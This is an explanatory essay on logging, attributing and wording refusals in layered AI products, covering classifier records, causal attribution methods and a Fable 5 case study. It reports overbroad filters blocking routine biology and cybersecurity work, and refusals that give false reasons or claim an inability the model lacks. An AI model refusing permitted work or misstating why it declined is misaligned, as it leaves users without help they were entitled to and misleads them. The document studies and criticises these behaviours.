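The record needs rows for components that never ran because without them a reader can't tell whether the core model passed the request, failed, or never received it. A failed component needs its own verdict, such as "error" or "timed out". If a fallback model had answered, the record would also list the model that declined and the model that replied.

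Verdict and action need separate columns because a component can flag a message without stopping it. If the operator had set the classifier only to report, its verdict on the engineer's log would be the same, but the action would be "continued", and a later refusal would have another cause. When several components flag a request, the record should keep all their verdicts, even if the product gives the user only one reason.

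Some values will be missing because the provider doesn't supply them. Anthropic returns a category but no score or threshold, so an operator using its classifiers should enter "not supplied" for those two values instead of leaving them blank, because a blank could also mean that the component has no score or that the operator's software lost it.

The record should state which severities the filter was set to block, because the name of a threshold setting can be ambiguous. Microsoft's overview of its guardrails describes the "Low" level as the least restrictive, but also says that it flags content of low severity and above, which is more than any other level flags. Staff reading "Low" in an old record could take it to mean either the least or the most restrictive setting.

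The operator must also check which settings applied to the request. A guardrail assigned to an agent, a program in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, fully overrides the underlying model's guardrail. According to Microsoft's configuration instructions, a developer can also specify a different guardrail for a single request. A record that copies the model's default settings could therefore show the wrong threshold. According to the same instructions, the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm check the latest user message in a chat, so the record should also note which text each component received.

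The record is longer when a system uses agents. Microsoft's guardrails can check the user's input, the agent's tool calls, the tools' responses and the final output. Anthropic warns that a single turn can produce several refusals when an agent hands work to subagents. Each check and subagent call needs its own entry, linked to the user's original request. Otherwise, the operator can't tell which refusal the user experienced.

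An operator's logs may already contain parts of such a record. KQL Search's *Agent Content Safety Filter Hits* gives a query that finds filter results in the activity logs of agents on Azure. The query retrieves the agent, the model, the conversation identifier, the source of the flagged content and whether the filter blocked it. The operator would still have to add its own account checks and the text the user read.

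### How the reason gets lost

An operator can log everything it receives and still not know why a request stopped. In Muru S's case, a model was searching and reading company files, and one run stopped with the reason content_filter although the file contained only a few company names. The moderator explained that the filter also checks the model's internal reasoning, its search queries and the text its tools return. When the filter stops a task, the service discards the intermediate reasoning. The operator therefore knows that a filter acted but not at which step, and an accurate record would list the step as "unknown". Google's code "OTHER" is similarly vague because it covers every reason without its own code. Google notes beside it that the API doesn't support all languages, so a message in an unsupported language might get the same code as a prompt that Google considers unacceptable.

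Software between the provider and the product can remove details that the provider returned. In *Frequent Instability Across all LLM Models*, Hastings (2026) reported frequent content_filter errors while using models on Azure to review source code. A Microsoft moderator advised him to look up the category in the filter results, but the error he had posted contained no filter results, only a general message and the word "content_filter". Another error in the post has fields for the provider and the "upstream" status, which suggests that a gateway had rewritten Azure's responses before they reached him. If so, Azure's original response may have included the missing category.

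In *Add AI Guardrail results into response?*, a user called Rjdudley described a similar loss before a change of supplier. Azure included its filter results in each response, and his organisation used them to give users feedback and to analyse blocks. When it tried guardrails on models hosted by Databricks, a data-platform company, it could not find any results in the logs. *Handling Azure OpenAI content filter errors per node*, a forum post about the chatbot platform Kore.ai, says the platform's interface doesn't show Azure's filter details directly, but developers can read them in the raw response. The safest practice is to save the raw response, including its headers, before any other software changes it. Azure's support staff use identifiers in the headers to trace a request.

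A record should identify the component that stopped a request from the response's fields, never from the wording of the reply, because a stock phrase can point to the wrong component. The Microsoft employee Xinyu He (2026), in *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"*, reported that a model had begun to answer even "hi" with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request," although nobody had changed the code or the instructions. Anyone reading that reply would have taken it for a model-generated refusal, but support staff wrote that the problem seemed to come from the system that controls content filtering, where the severity threshold for the GPT-5 series was set to high. Their explanation may be incomplete, because switching off the web search tool had also made the refusals stop. Mujtaba received the same sentence, and it is no better as evidence of the cause in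 that case.

Anthropic recommends that operators provide their own user-friendly text for refusals. An operator whose record contains only "content_filter" will be tempted to fill in a likely reason, such as violence or hacking. If the record doesn't contain the reason, the message should leave it out. The software can enforce this by filling in the reason only from the record and choosing a more general template when that field is null.

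A change of rules can also make an old refusal impossible to explain. Suppose the software company raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 the day after the engineer's complaint. A support worker who sends the same log through the system will see it pass, and may tell the engineer that nothing blocked it. Without the old threshold and classifier version, the worker can't tell that it was blocked. Google doesn't update its cloud platform's configurable filters for a model after releasing the model, so operators there can identify the filter from the model version, but they still have to save their own thresholds. Where a provider can retune a classifier without changing its version number, the operator should save the date and all the returned results, and treat a repeat test as evidence about the current system only.

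Operators can recover some lost reasons by comparing many records. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for an older model, advises them to log blocked requests and look for patterns in the false positives. That model's filters targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but encoded text, hexadecimal sequences and code version identifiers could also trigger them. Server logs often contain such strings. A single record of a security engineer flagged over weapons would be hard to explain, but fifty such records that all contained encoded text would suggest a cause. The operator could test that hypothesis by removing the encoded text and sending the messages again.

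This kind of analysis requires the operator to keep messages for some time, because the provider may not have a copy. Microsoft states that it does not store prompts or answers for content filtering. If the software company deletes its logs after a day and the engineer complains after a week, the company may be unable to check what she says happened. But keeping everything indefinitely could expose sensitive data. Her message contains part of a server log, which could include internet addresses, user names or even passwords, and anyone who runs a query like KQL Search's sees the full prompt and response along with the filter results.

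The operator can reduce this conflict by storing the decision and the message separately. It could delete the message after a short period but keep a record of the components, versions, scores and displayed text until the time for complaints has passed. The record could also include a hash, a short code computed from the message. Anthropic similarly stores a hash of a conversation and the name of the model, but not the messages, to remember which model served the conversation after a fallback. If the engineer has kept her original message, the software company can compute its hash again and confirm that the record belongs to it. A plain hash gives little protection to short messages, because someone with access to the record could try likely messages until one matched. Computing the hash with a secret key, stored away from the records, prevents this.

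## Finding the reason when several components were involved

The decision record for the engineer's log contains one objection, from the input classifier, which seems to be the reason for the refusal. The core model and the output classifier never ran, and either might also have refused the log. Other records contain two objections, or a single score to which several components contributed. To find the operative reason, the operator needs a method that also works for these records.

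### The removal test

To find the reason for a refusal, the operator can ask whether the user would have got an answer without a given component's objection. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The operator leaves the component in place, changes its verdict to "passed", and works out what the rest of the system would have done. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, argues against removing whole steps from an AI pipeline, because the remaining steps then run in conditions they would not normally meet. Changing a verdict mostly avoids this problem, since classifiers pass requests all the time.

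The procedure has six steps.

1. Read from the record which components objected, in what order they ran, and which thresholds applied.
2. Run the components that never ran, and mark their verdicts as obtained later.
3. Change each objection to "passed", one at a time, and work out whether the user would have got an answer.
4. If only one of these changes produces an answer, that component's objection is the operative reason.
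5. If none of them does, change the objections in pairs, then in larger groups, until the user would get an answer. The smallest such group contains every obstacle she faces, though perhaps only one of them stopped her request.
6. If several of the changes each produce an answer, the components refused jointly and the operative reason is their combination.

### Case 1: only the input classifier objected

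The software company changes the input classifier's verdict on the log to "passed" and sends the log to the core model. The model explains the log in all 20 runs, and the output classifier passes every answer. The request was therefore refused because the input classifier gave the log a score of 0.83 for cyberattack content.

The company could not have reached this result from the original record alone. If the core model had refused the log in all 20 runs, changing the classifier's verdict would still have led to a refusal, this time from the core model.

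### Case 2: two components would each have stopped the request

Suppose instead that the log comes from a server running another company's software, and that the support assistant has a policy rule, "discuss only our products", which a separate program enforces after the input classifier runs. The classifier stops the log, so the program never checks it. When the company that runs the assistant later tests the log against the rule, the program rejects it too.

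The removal test now gives the absurd result that neither component was the reason for the refusal. The classifier and the rule would each have stopped the log on its own, so removing only one of them would not have gotten the engineer an answer.

This is a familiar problem in philosophy. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

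Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution is to describe the situation with variables and equations, then apply the but-for test while holding some of the other facts fixed. In the 2015 version, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- X and the outcome both happened.
- There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep the values they actually had, changing X prevents the outcome.
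- X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

For the engineer's log, let CF mean that the classifier flags the log and RF that the rule would reject it. CS and RS mean that the classifier or the rule actually stops it, and B means that the system refuses. The equations are:

- CS = CF
- RS = RF and not CS
- B = CS or RS

In the actual event, CF, RF, CS and B are all 1, and RS is 0 because the rule never ran. If we hold RS at 0 and change CF to 0, B becomes 0, so the classifier's flag is a cause of the refusal. Changing RF to 0 leaves CS at 1 and the log blocked, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so the rule is not a cause.

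The result would be different if both components had run at the same time and the system refused when either objected. The equation would then be B = CF or RF, like Halpern's example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Preventing the fire requires changing both events, so the 2015 definition treats the pair as the cause and each event as part of it. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, each event was a cause in its own right. Halpern concedes that he knows of no way to prove one definition right, and what counts as a cause also depends on the equations. An operator at least knows its own equations, because it decided the order in which its components run.

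Under the definition, the classifier stopped the engineer's message, but she also wants to know what she can do about it. If she hears only about the classifier, she might remove the attack strings or apply for verified access, and then run into the product rule. If she hears only about the rule, she might take the log to another assistant that uses the same classifier. The refusal should therefore mention both and say which one acted: "A filter stopped this message as possible cyberattack content. This assistant also discusses only our own products, so it could not have explained this log anyway." Saying that both components blocked the message would be inaccurate, because the rule never ran.

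### Case 3: a combined score

Some systems add several signals together and refuse when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the company uses the three signals below, with a threshold of 0.60.

| Signal | Score | Weight | Contribution | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text resembles cyberattack content | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| The request is unusual for this account | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
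| The network address has a poor reputation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Total | | | 0.62 | |

Removing any one signal brings the total below 0.60, so the test correctly identifies all three as causes. But an operator who stops after testing the first signal will report that the text caused the refusal, even though the text contributed only 0.24 and could not have caused a refusal alone. The stated reason has to name the combination: "Several signals together put this message over our risk limit, and none of them would have done so alone." US credit law has a rule on the reasons lenders must give when they use combined scoring systems.

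A signal can contribute the most to a score without being more responsible than the others for the refusal. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) examines failures that happen only when two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible, and the effects add up to about twice the real one. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. In the table, all three signals are needed to reach 0.60, so whichever is added last makes the difference. Each signal is last in a third of the possible orders and gets a third of the credit, although the account signal supplies 45% of the total and the network address only 16%.

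The result also depends on what value replaces a removed signal. The table uses zero, but harmless messages might typically score 0.45 for network address. With that value, the total would be 0.61 and the system would still refuse, so the explanation would no longer include the network address. An operator should choose these replacement values in advance and record them.

*HANSARD*, by Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), offers a measure that can sort such cases in bulk. It was designed for harm caused by groups of AI agents. The paper raises the concern that an act spread over interchangeable agents could leave no single agent responsible under the but-for test. The measure is ρ = (v(all) − the sum of v for each agent) / v(all), where v is how much the probability of harm falls when an agent, or the whole group, does not act. With refusal in place of harm and components in place of agents,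 ρ is 0 for the single objection, 1 for the two sufficient objections and −2 for the combined score. An operator could use these values to choose a message template for each refusal.

### Objections that the order of components hides

When a component stops a request, the record usually doesn't show what later components would have done. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured this effect in systems that combine a guardrail with a model that can also refuse, where a block replaces the model's answer. Of the refusals credited to the guardrail, the share actually due to it was 0%, 41–45% or 99% in three settings that would look identical in a results table. When the guardrail blocked less, the model refused more, and total refusals changed much less than the guardrail's contribution.

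Some systems skip checks by design. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a slower classifier runs only if a fast one's confidence falls below a set level, so only uncertain requests take the extra time for transfer and a second classification. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a similar arrangement within a single classifier, which calculates its more compute-intensive terms only when the others leave it uncertain. If the fast stage is confident that the engineer's log is an attack, the slower stage never scores it.

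Running every classifier on refused requests adds little delay on average. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives 50–90 milliseconds per request for separate classifiers on one graphics card. A probe that reads the activations of a model already processing the text adds only about 4 milliseconds. Three extra separate classifiers would take 150–270 milliseconds if run one after another. The operator needs them only for refused requests, so if the system refuses one request in a hundred, they add an average of about 1.5–2.7 milliseconds per request. They can also run after the user has seen a first message, although that message can't include their results.

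The core model is harder to run on a blocked request than a classifier is. It costs more, and it may write what the filter was meant to prevent, so the operator has to keep the answer away from users and delete it after the test. Where the provider controls the classifier, the operator may be unable to switch it off to see what the model would have done. Resending blocked requests could also count against the operator's account, since OpenAI adds checks after a series of requests it rates as risky. If the operator does not test the later components, the record should list their verdicts as "unknown", and the message should not promise that removing one obstacle will be enough.

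### When a replay misleads

A component run later may give a different verdict from the one it would have given during the original request. Language models choose words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent models the same prompts with different random seeds, the numbers that fix those choices. At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, were refused in some runs and complied with in others. At temperature 0, which should remove the random choice, results still varied for 5–12% of prompts, although some of that variation came from the program that judged the answers.

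One replay of a borderline request is therefore weak evidence. Even if the model answers in all 20 of 20 replays, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After that result, the engineer can log that the core model would probably have answered, but not that it certainly would have.

Mahale cites a measurement by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. The outputs varied because the load on the server changed, which affected how it grouped requests and slightly altered the arithmetic. The first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical in every run, so a refusal in the opening sentence might have been too. Outputs could diverge much earlier on a prompt that the model was almost equally likely to refuse or answer.

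Replays can also agree with each other and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an agent's environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The agent was a fixed script rather than a language model, and its tools failed at random. The five copies agreed with each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the random number sequence. Once they restored that too, every replay matched the original.

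An operator should therefore replay the request with nothing changed before testing any removal. If the classifier no longer scores the log at 0.83, the removal test would be run on a different system from the one that produced the refusal. Mahale adds that a replay is valid only within one fixed set of hardware and software. Operators who can't keep old versions running can still use the recorded verdicts to work out how the first two components contributed to a refusal, but they can't recover the verdict of a component that never ran.

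Testing whether a component caused a refusal requires changing its verdict, not just rerunning it to see whether the verdict varies. A rule that matches banned words gives the same verdict every time, so rerunning it would show zero effect even if the rule caused the refusal. Mahale calls a zero of this kind "the absence of a measurement".

### How accurate automatic attribution is

A refusal is fairly easy to explain when only a few components were involved and their verdicts were recorded. In a system of agents, dozens of steps may come before a refusal, and researchers have tried to automate the search for the step responsible. Most of this work concerns failed tasks, not refusals. Typically, a language model judge reads the log of a failed run and names the agent or step at fault.

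Shah reports that the best accuracy in naming the exact step that caused a failure was only about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. *FALAT* (2026) improved on early results by following the dependencies between steps. *Who&When Pro* provides 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some step and then inserting an error, so the cause is known. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested judges on one group of these runs and on Aegis, a benchmark in which the task is to name every faulty agent in a conversation.

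| Test | What the method had to name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems (*FALAT*) | Agent | 68.0% |
| | Exact step | 46.0% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems (*FALAT*) | Agent | 73.0% |
| | Exact step | 29.1% |
| Who&When Pro, one text-game agent (Xu and Gao) | Exact step | 56.3–58.8%, three models without special training |
| Aegis (Xu and Gao) | Exact set of faulty agents | 20.7%, GPT-4.1 |

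The Aegis figure is the most relevant to refusals with several causes, and it is the lowest in the table. But GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Higher scores may not mean better attribution. Xu and Gao found that a simple word-based classifier, reading one step's reasoning at a time, located every inserted error in the text-game runs. A person would find the mistake by comparing that step with the rest of the run, which the classifier never did. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7–100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Xu and Gao's results are a reason to check what such scores measure before relying on them.

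Low scores can be misleading too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts mark the steps that caused failures in 289 logs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. The researchers argue that models look worse than they are when a benchmark accepts only one answer. Mahale found a similar ambiguity in a simulated chain of four steps. One method picked the last step at which a new decision could have changed the outcome, and another picked the step whose own action made the most difference. The two methods picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs, and Mahale considers both answers defensible. Sometimes there may be no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation and says that only the whole set of agents can then be named.

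Pakhomov and Nijkamp have a more basic objection to using judges, which is that a judge reading a finished log can't distinguish what caused a failure from what happened alongside it. The alternative is to change a step and rerun what follows. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this by replacing a step and checking whether the task then succeeds. Shah's method also reruns the later steps. In a simulation with a known answer, it divided the credit almost equally between two jointly responsible steps, at 0.44 and 0.45. This shows that the calculation works, but not that it would be accurate in a real product.

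An operator should therefore compute the operative reason from recorded verdicts wherever it can, rather than ask a language model to read the log and identify the component responsible. A language model could still suggest which steps to test in a long agent run. *SETA* (2026) varies a system's inputs many times and counts how often each component deviates. This can show an operator which component causes the most problems overall, but not why the system refused the engineer.

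### What a classifier can report about its own ground

Once the operator knows that the input classifier caused the refusal, the engineer may reasonably ask what in her log triggered the classifier. Most classifiers return only a label, a category or a score, without identifying the words that led to it. Only three of the 18 guardrail models that *TRACE* (2026) evaluated generate explanations for their judgements. Speed is one likely reason. *RealGuard* (2026) makes routine decisions in 27–57 milliseconds, 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning.

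Some newer classifiers point to particular words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes one that must copy the exact unsafe words from the prompt after giving its verdict. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses one classifier to judge the prompt and another to mark each word as safe or unsafe. These two classifiers share an underlying model of the text, but the words the second marks as unsafe may not be the ones that determined the first's verdict.

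The operator can check by applying the removal test to the text itself. If the classifier marks one attack string in the engineer's log, the company can delete that string and score the log again. A fall from 0.83 to 0.40 would show that the string mattered. If the score stays above 0.80, the string may be irrelevant, or the log may contain another string that is enough on its own to keep the score high, as with the two sufficient objections. To find out, the company would have to delete strings in groups. Until then, it can tell the engineer that the filter flagged "possible cyberattack content", but it should not tell her which line caused the flag.

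## Writing the message the user sees

Now that the software company has traced the refusal to its input classifier, it has to tell the engineer in a few sentences. In place of "I can't help with harmful activities", it could write:

> We did not explain this log. An automated filter stopped your message before the assistant received it, because the text resembled cyberattack content. The filter did not assess your purpose, and it sometimes flags harmless messages. A shorter extract may get through, or you can describe the traffic without pasting the log. If you think we got this wrong, you can send our support team the reference req-4471.

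### The parts of the message

The message begins with the task the system did not do. "We did not explain this log" covers one task and one message, not log analysis in general. If the system had withheld only part of an answer, this sentence would say which part. It would also change after a fallback, because the user then gets an answer from another model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says users will see a notice about the switch and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it.

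The message then names the kind of component that stopped the request. Most users don't need the classifier's name or version, so "an automated filter" is enough. Adding "before the assistant received it" can keep the engineer from arguing with a model that never received her log.

The phrase "your message" needs care because text that the user never typed can cause a block. Anthropic checks everything that Fable 5 reads, including memory, files and web search results. The engineer pasted her log into the chat, but a more capable assistant might have fetched it from the server. In that case, the company should write "something in this conversation" instead.

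The reason given for a refusal should describe the text, not the person who sent it. In coding refusals, Li and colleagues recorded a "negative stance" when a model presented the request or its intent as wrong, but not when it only named a disallowed category of content. Saying that the text "resembled cyberattack content" names a category, whereas referring to "harmful activities" implies that the engineer is doing something wrong.

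The company must then make clear how sure the system is. Refusals written by core models are a poor guide to this. Li and colleagues found no hedges, words that soften the certainty of a refusal, from any of the 16 models. A model can reasonably be definite that it is refusing. The company can be equally definite that its filter stopped the log, but not that the log was part of an attack.

Advice about what the user can still do should include only steps that have a fair chance of working. When content is flagged, the advice can suggest editing the earlier message before retrying, since Anthropic tells Fable 5 users that this often helps. The same suggestion would waste the user's time if their account is restricted. If a second rule would also have stopped the log, the advice should mention that too.

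The last part of the message explains how to contest the decision. A complaint has to reach someone who can change the filter, and the reference number lets that person find the decision record. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks through a "Send feedback" option and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards. Feedback of this kind is different from an appeal, so a company that reads such reports only in bulk should not write "we will review your case".

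Some screens have room for only one line. "An automated filter stopped this message as possible cyberattack content" covers the first four parts, with "possible" expressing the doubt. The company can put the remaining advice behind a link.

### A sentence for each component

The engineer's message would be false if another component had stopped her request. An operator therefore needs a separate template for each cause.

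| Cause | True sentence | Common false sentence | What is wrong with the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account rule | "Your account doesn't currently have access to this kind of help, so we did not process your message." | "I can't discuss this topic." | It blames the content, so the user will try rewording it |
| Input classifier | "Our filter stopped your message as possible cyberattack content before the assistant received it." | "I can't help with harmful activities." | It accuses the user and names the wrong decision-maker |
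| Operator instruction | "This company has set me up to discuss only its own products." | "I don't know anything about other companies' servers." | It claims an inability that the model doesn't have |
| Core model | "The assistant declined to explain this log. The reason it gave was that the log contains working attack commands." | "Our safety filter blocked this message." | No filter acted |
| Output filter | "The assistant wrote an answer, but our filter withheld it because it may contain personal data." | "The assistant was unable to answer." | The assistant did answer |
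| Unknown cause | "We did not answer this message, and our records don't show why." | "Your message violated our usage policy." | It invents a ground |

Most of these sentences can be fixed text that the software selects using the decision record. The exception is a refusal caused by an operator instruction, because the core model writes it and the operator would have to detect it before replacing it with a template. The operator can instead include the true sentence in the instructions, for the model to use when a user asks about something outside the permitted subjects.

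Staff may dislike telling users that the cause of a refusal is unknown, because it makes the company look careless. If the product sends that message often, the company probably does have a problem with its records. A confident guess would hide that problem and wrongly accuse some users of breaking rules.

### "Was flagged" or "is harmful"

An operator might think that "our filter flagged your message" and "your message is harmful" are near enough the same. For most of the people who receive it, the second sentence could be false. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real product. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests:

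| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 500 | about 595 |

Only 95 of the 595 flagged requests are harmful, or about 16%. The general formula for this share is

share = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of all requests that are harmful, c is the proportion of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The classifier makes a mistake on only one harmless request in 200. But there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so the mistakes still outnumber the correct flags by about five to one.

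A classifier that caught every harmful request would only raise the share from 16% to 17%. The false positive rate matters much more. It would have to fall from 0.5% to below 0.1% before "is harmful" was true more often than not, and to about 0.005%, or one harmless request in 20,000, before it was true 95% of the time.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the mix of users. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, 66% of flags would be correct, and if 1 in 10,000 were, about 2% would be. Security engineers are likely to be wrongly flagged more often than average, because they paste attack strings into harmless questions. If the classifier flagged 5% of their harmless requests, and 1 in 1,000 of their requests was harmful, only about 2% of their flags would be correct.

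The message can't describe the engineer's score of 0.83 as "83% likely to be harmful". If the scores were calibrated, at least 80% of the flagged requests would be harmful, but in these figures only 16% are.

A filter that stops five harmless requests for each harmful one may still be worth using if a rare success by an attacker could be catastrophic. The operator needs much less evidence to justify stopping a message than to justify telling its sender that the message is harmful.

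Anthropic gives this kind of justification for Fable 5's biology classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic and a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It deliberately blocked some requests that were very likely benign as a safety margin. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

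That percentage allows a rough estimate of how often "is harmful" would have been false. For every 100 biology fallbacks under the old classifier, about 85 disappeared under the new one. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either good or bad ends). Some of the 85 may be harmful requests that it misses, but if it works as described, most were harmless. The other 15 include dual-use work such as virology and drug design, much of which is legitimate. The estimate depends on Anthropic's own tests and covers only biology, not server logs.

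### How users receive a refusal

Most studies of refusal wording measure whether people like it. Li and colleagues review several of them. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that users often judged brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than replies that informed or redirected them. Participants in a study by Zheng and colleagues (2025) viewed direct refusals without an explanation more negatively than replies that gave safe general information but withheld details someone could use to cause harm. Tang and colleagues (2026) studied mental health support, where a refusal can affect a person's continuing relationship with the system as well as the single request.

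These findings concern how people received a refusal, not whether its reason was true. A false reason can score well on every quality that Wester and colleagues measured. For example, "This log contains commands that could damage your server, so here are some general safety tips" is informative and offers an alternative, but it would give a false reason if an account rule had stopped the request. An operator who picks the message with the best ratings could therefore choose a false explanation. The operator should discard every message that the decision record contradicts before comparing ratings.

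Some blocks also make it harder to provide the style that users prefer. Li and colleagues found that 39% of model-written refusals included some substantive help in place of what the user had asked for, and 55% offered to help with something else. A core model can do this because it has read the request. But when an input classifier stops a log before any model reads it, a fixed message can't contain general information about that log. The operator could write standard help for each category, such as a guide to reading server logs safely, or use a fallback model.

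Whether to apologise is a smaller matter of style, and an operator can choose either way without making the message less accurate. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that the figure had fallen to 0–4% by early 2026. A company can sincerely say "Sorry, our filter stopped this message" before it knows whether the flag was a mistake, because it is apologising for the inconvenience.

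Knowing what people do after reading different reasons would be more useful. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason given may affect whether users change their behaviour, distrust the model or rephrase the request, but they leave this to future user studies. The studies discussed here do not measure whether users act on the reason, so the case for telling the engineer about the filter depends on what she could do with that information.

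### The rules developers set for their models

When the core model writes the refusal, its developer's rules apply. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a model that can't follow an instruction should say so and then try to follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. With the log, the model could explain what each attack string was meant to do and tell the engineer, as the rule requires, that the answer leaves out a working version of the attack.

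In September 2025, OpenAI changed its recommended style of refusal to "safe completion", according to its *Model Release Notes*. In a safe completion, the model serves the user's underlying need without giving the harmful details. OpenAI expected this to make replies near safety limits more helpful and transparent. In August 2026, it added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

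A model that pretends to be unable to do something conflicts with a different rule. OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists truthfulness among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. An instruction to discuss only the company's products limits the model's topics but does not tell it to lie about what it knows. The model would therefore breach the default by saying "I don't know anything about other companies' servers," but it could say "I've been set up to discuss only this company's products."

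The duty to be explicit has an exception for privileged information, such as instructions that an operator wants to keep confidential. The model may then have to leave out part of the reason, but it does not have to invent another. For example, it can say "I can't discuss that here" instead of "I don't know", which would give the user a false reason.

These rules are less strict for operators than for OpenAI. In its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI commits to being transparent with people about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. It encourages companies that build on its API to do the same but does not require it. The software company could use an OpenAI model and keep its reasons from the engineer without violating this commitment.

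More importantly for a composite system, the rules apply only to the core model. OpenAI writes that the document describes "the model, not the entire product", which also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. The March post adds that a model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. A model could follow every rule on honesty and still appear to lie if a filter makes the product display a false sentence in the model's name.

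Messages with the role "assistant" normally come from the language model, but OpenAI's Model Spec notes that developers can insert assistant messages that the model did not generate. When the software company inserts "I can't help with harmful activities" this way, it is responsible for whether the message is true. The company could hold its fixed messages to the standards OpenAI sets for the model, by being open about what the system did not do and never claiming an inability that doesn't exist.

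Published rules are also weak evidence of how models behave today. OpenAI says the document usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, and that its production models do not yet fully follow it.

### The Fable 5 notice

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would respond to queries on some topics instead. It disabled Fable 5 after a US export control order on 12 June, and users were posting screenshots of the restored model by 1 July. NDTV Profit (2026) quotes the notice in those screenshots, which began "Fable's safeguards flagged this message." The notice warned that the safeguards were intentionally broad and "may flag safe, routine coding, cybersecurity or biology work", and said the measure let Anthropic sooner introduce capabilities at the level of Mythos, its most advanced class of models.

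Much of this is good. The notice attributes the decision to safeguards and avoids "I". It describes the message as flagged, not as harmful, and says the flag may be a mistake, which matched the company's public position. The Polish report *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (Spider's Web, 2026) says an Anthropic spokesperson told The Verge in June that the safeguards were excessively conservative and would block most queries related to biological work.

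The wording has weaknesses too. The quoted sentence lists three fields but does not identify the one that triggered the flag. "This message" could be wrong when the cause was a file or a stored memory. The remark about releasing capabilities sooner explains why Anthropic set the filter so broadly, but a user who asked how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly would still not know what in the question had triggered the filter. "Fable's safeguards" could mean programs around the model or the model's own caution.

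NDTV Profit wrote as if it understood the notice in the second way. It reported that the model was "refusing" to answer basic biology questions and called the notice "the AI agent's message". It also credited Fable 5 with a basic answer about mitochondria that came with the notice, although under the fallback arrangement another model would normally have written that answer.

Other reports had used similar language in June. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) made the model the subject of its headline. The title of the Spider's Web report translates roughly as "The most powerful AI in the world doesn't want to talk about a runny nose", and the article lists cell membranes, hay fever and asthma drugs among the subjects the model refused. La Opinión's *Claude Fable 5 no responderá preguntas de biología básica*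 (2026) describes the model as refusing and deliberately stepping aside, but also explains that automatic classifiers flag the request and that users see a message about it. These writers had access to the correct explanation but still described the refusals as the model's decision.

Some reporters avoided this. Fortune (2026) wrote that the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology "openly redirect users to a less powerful model with a visible notification". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered a downgrade. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. A headline claiming that Fable 5 refuses to discuss protein would have been out of date almost immediately, which is another reason for a notice to describe a single event rather than a standing rule.

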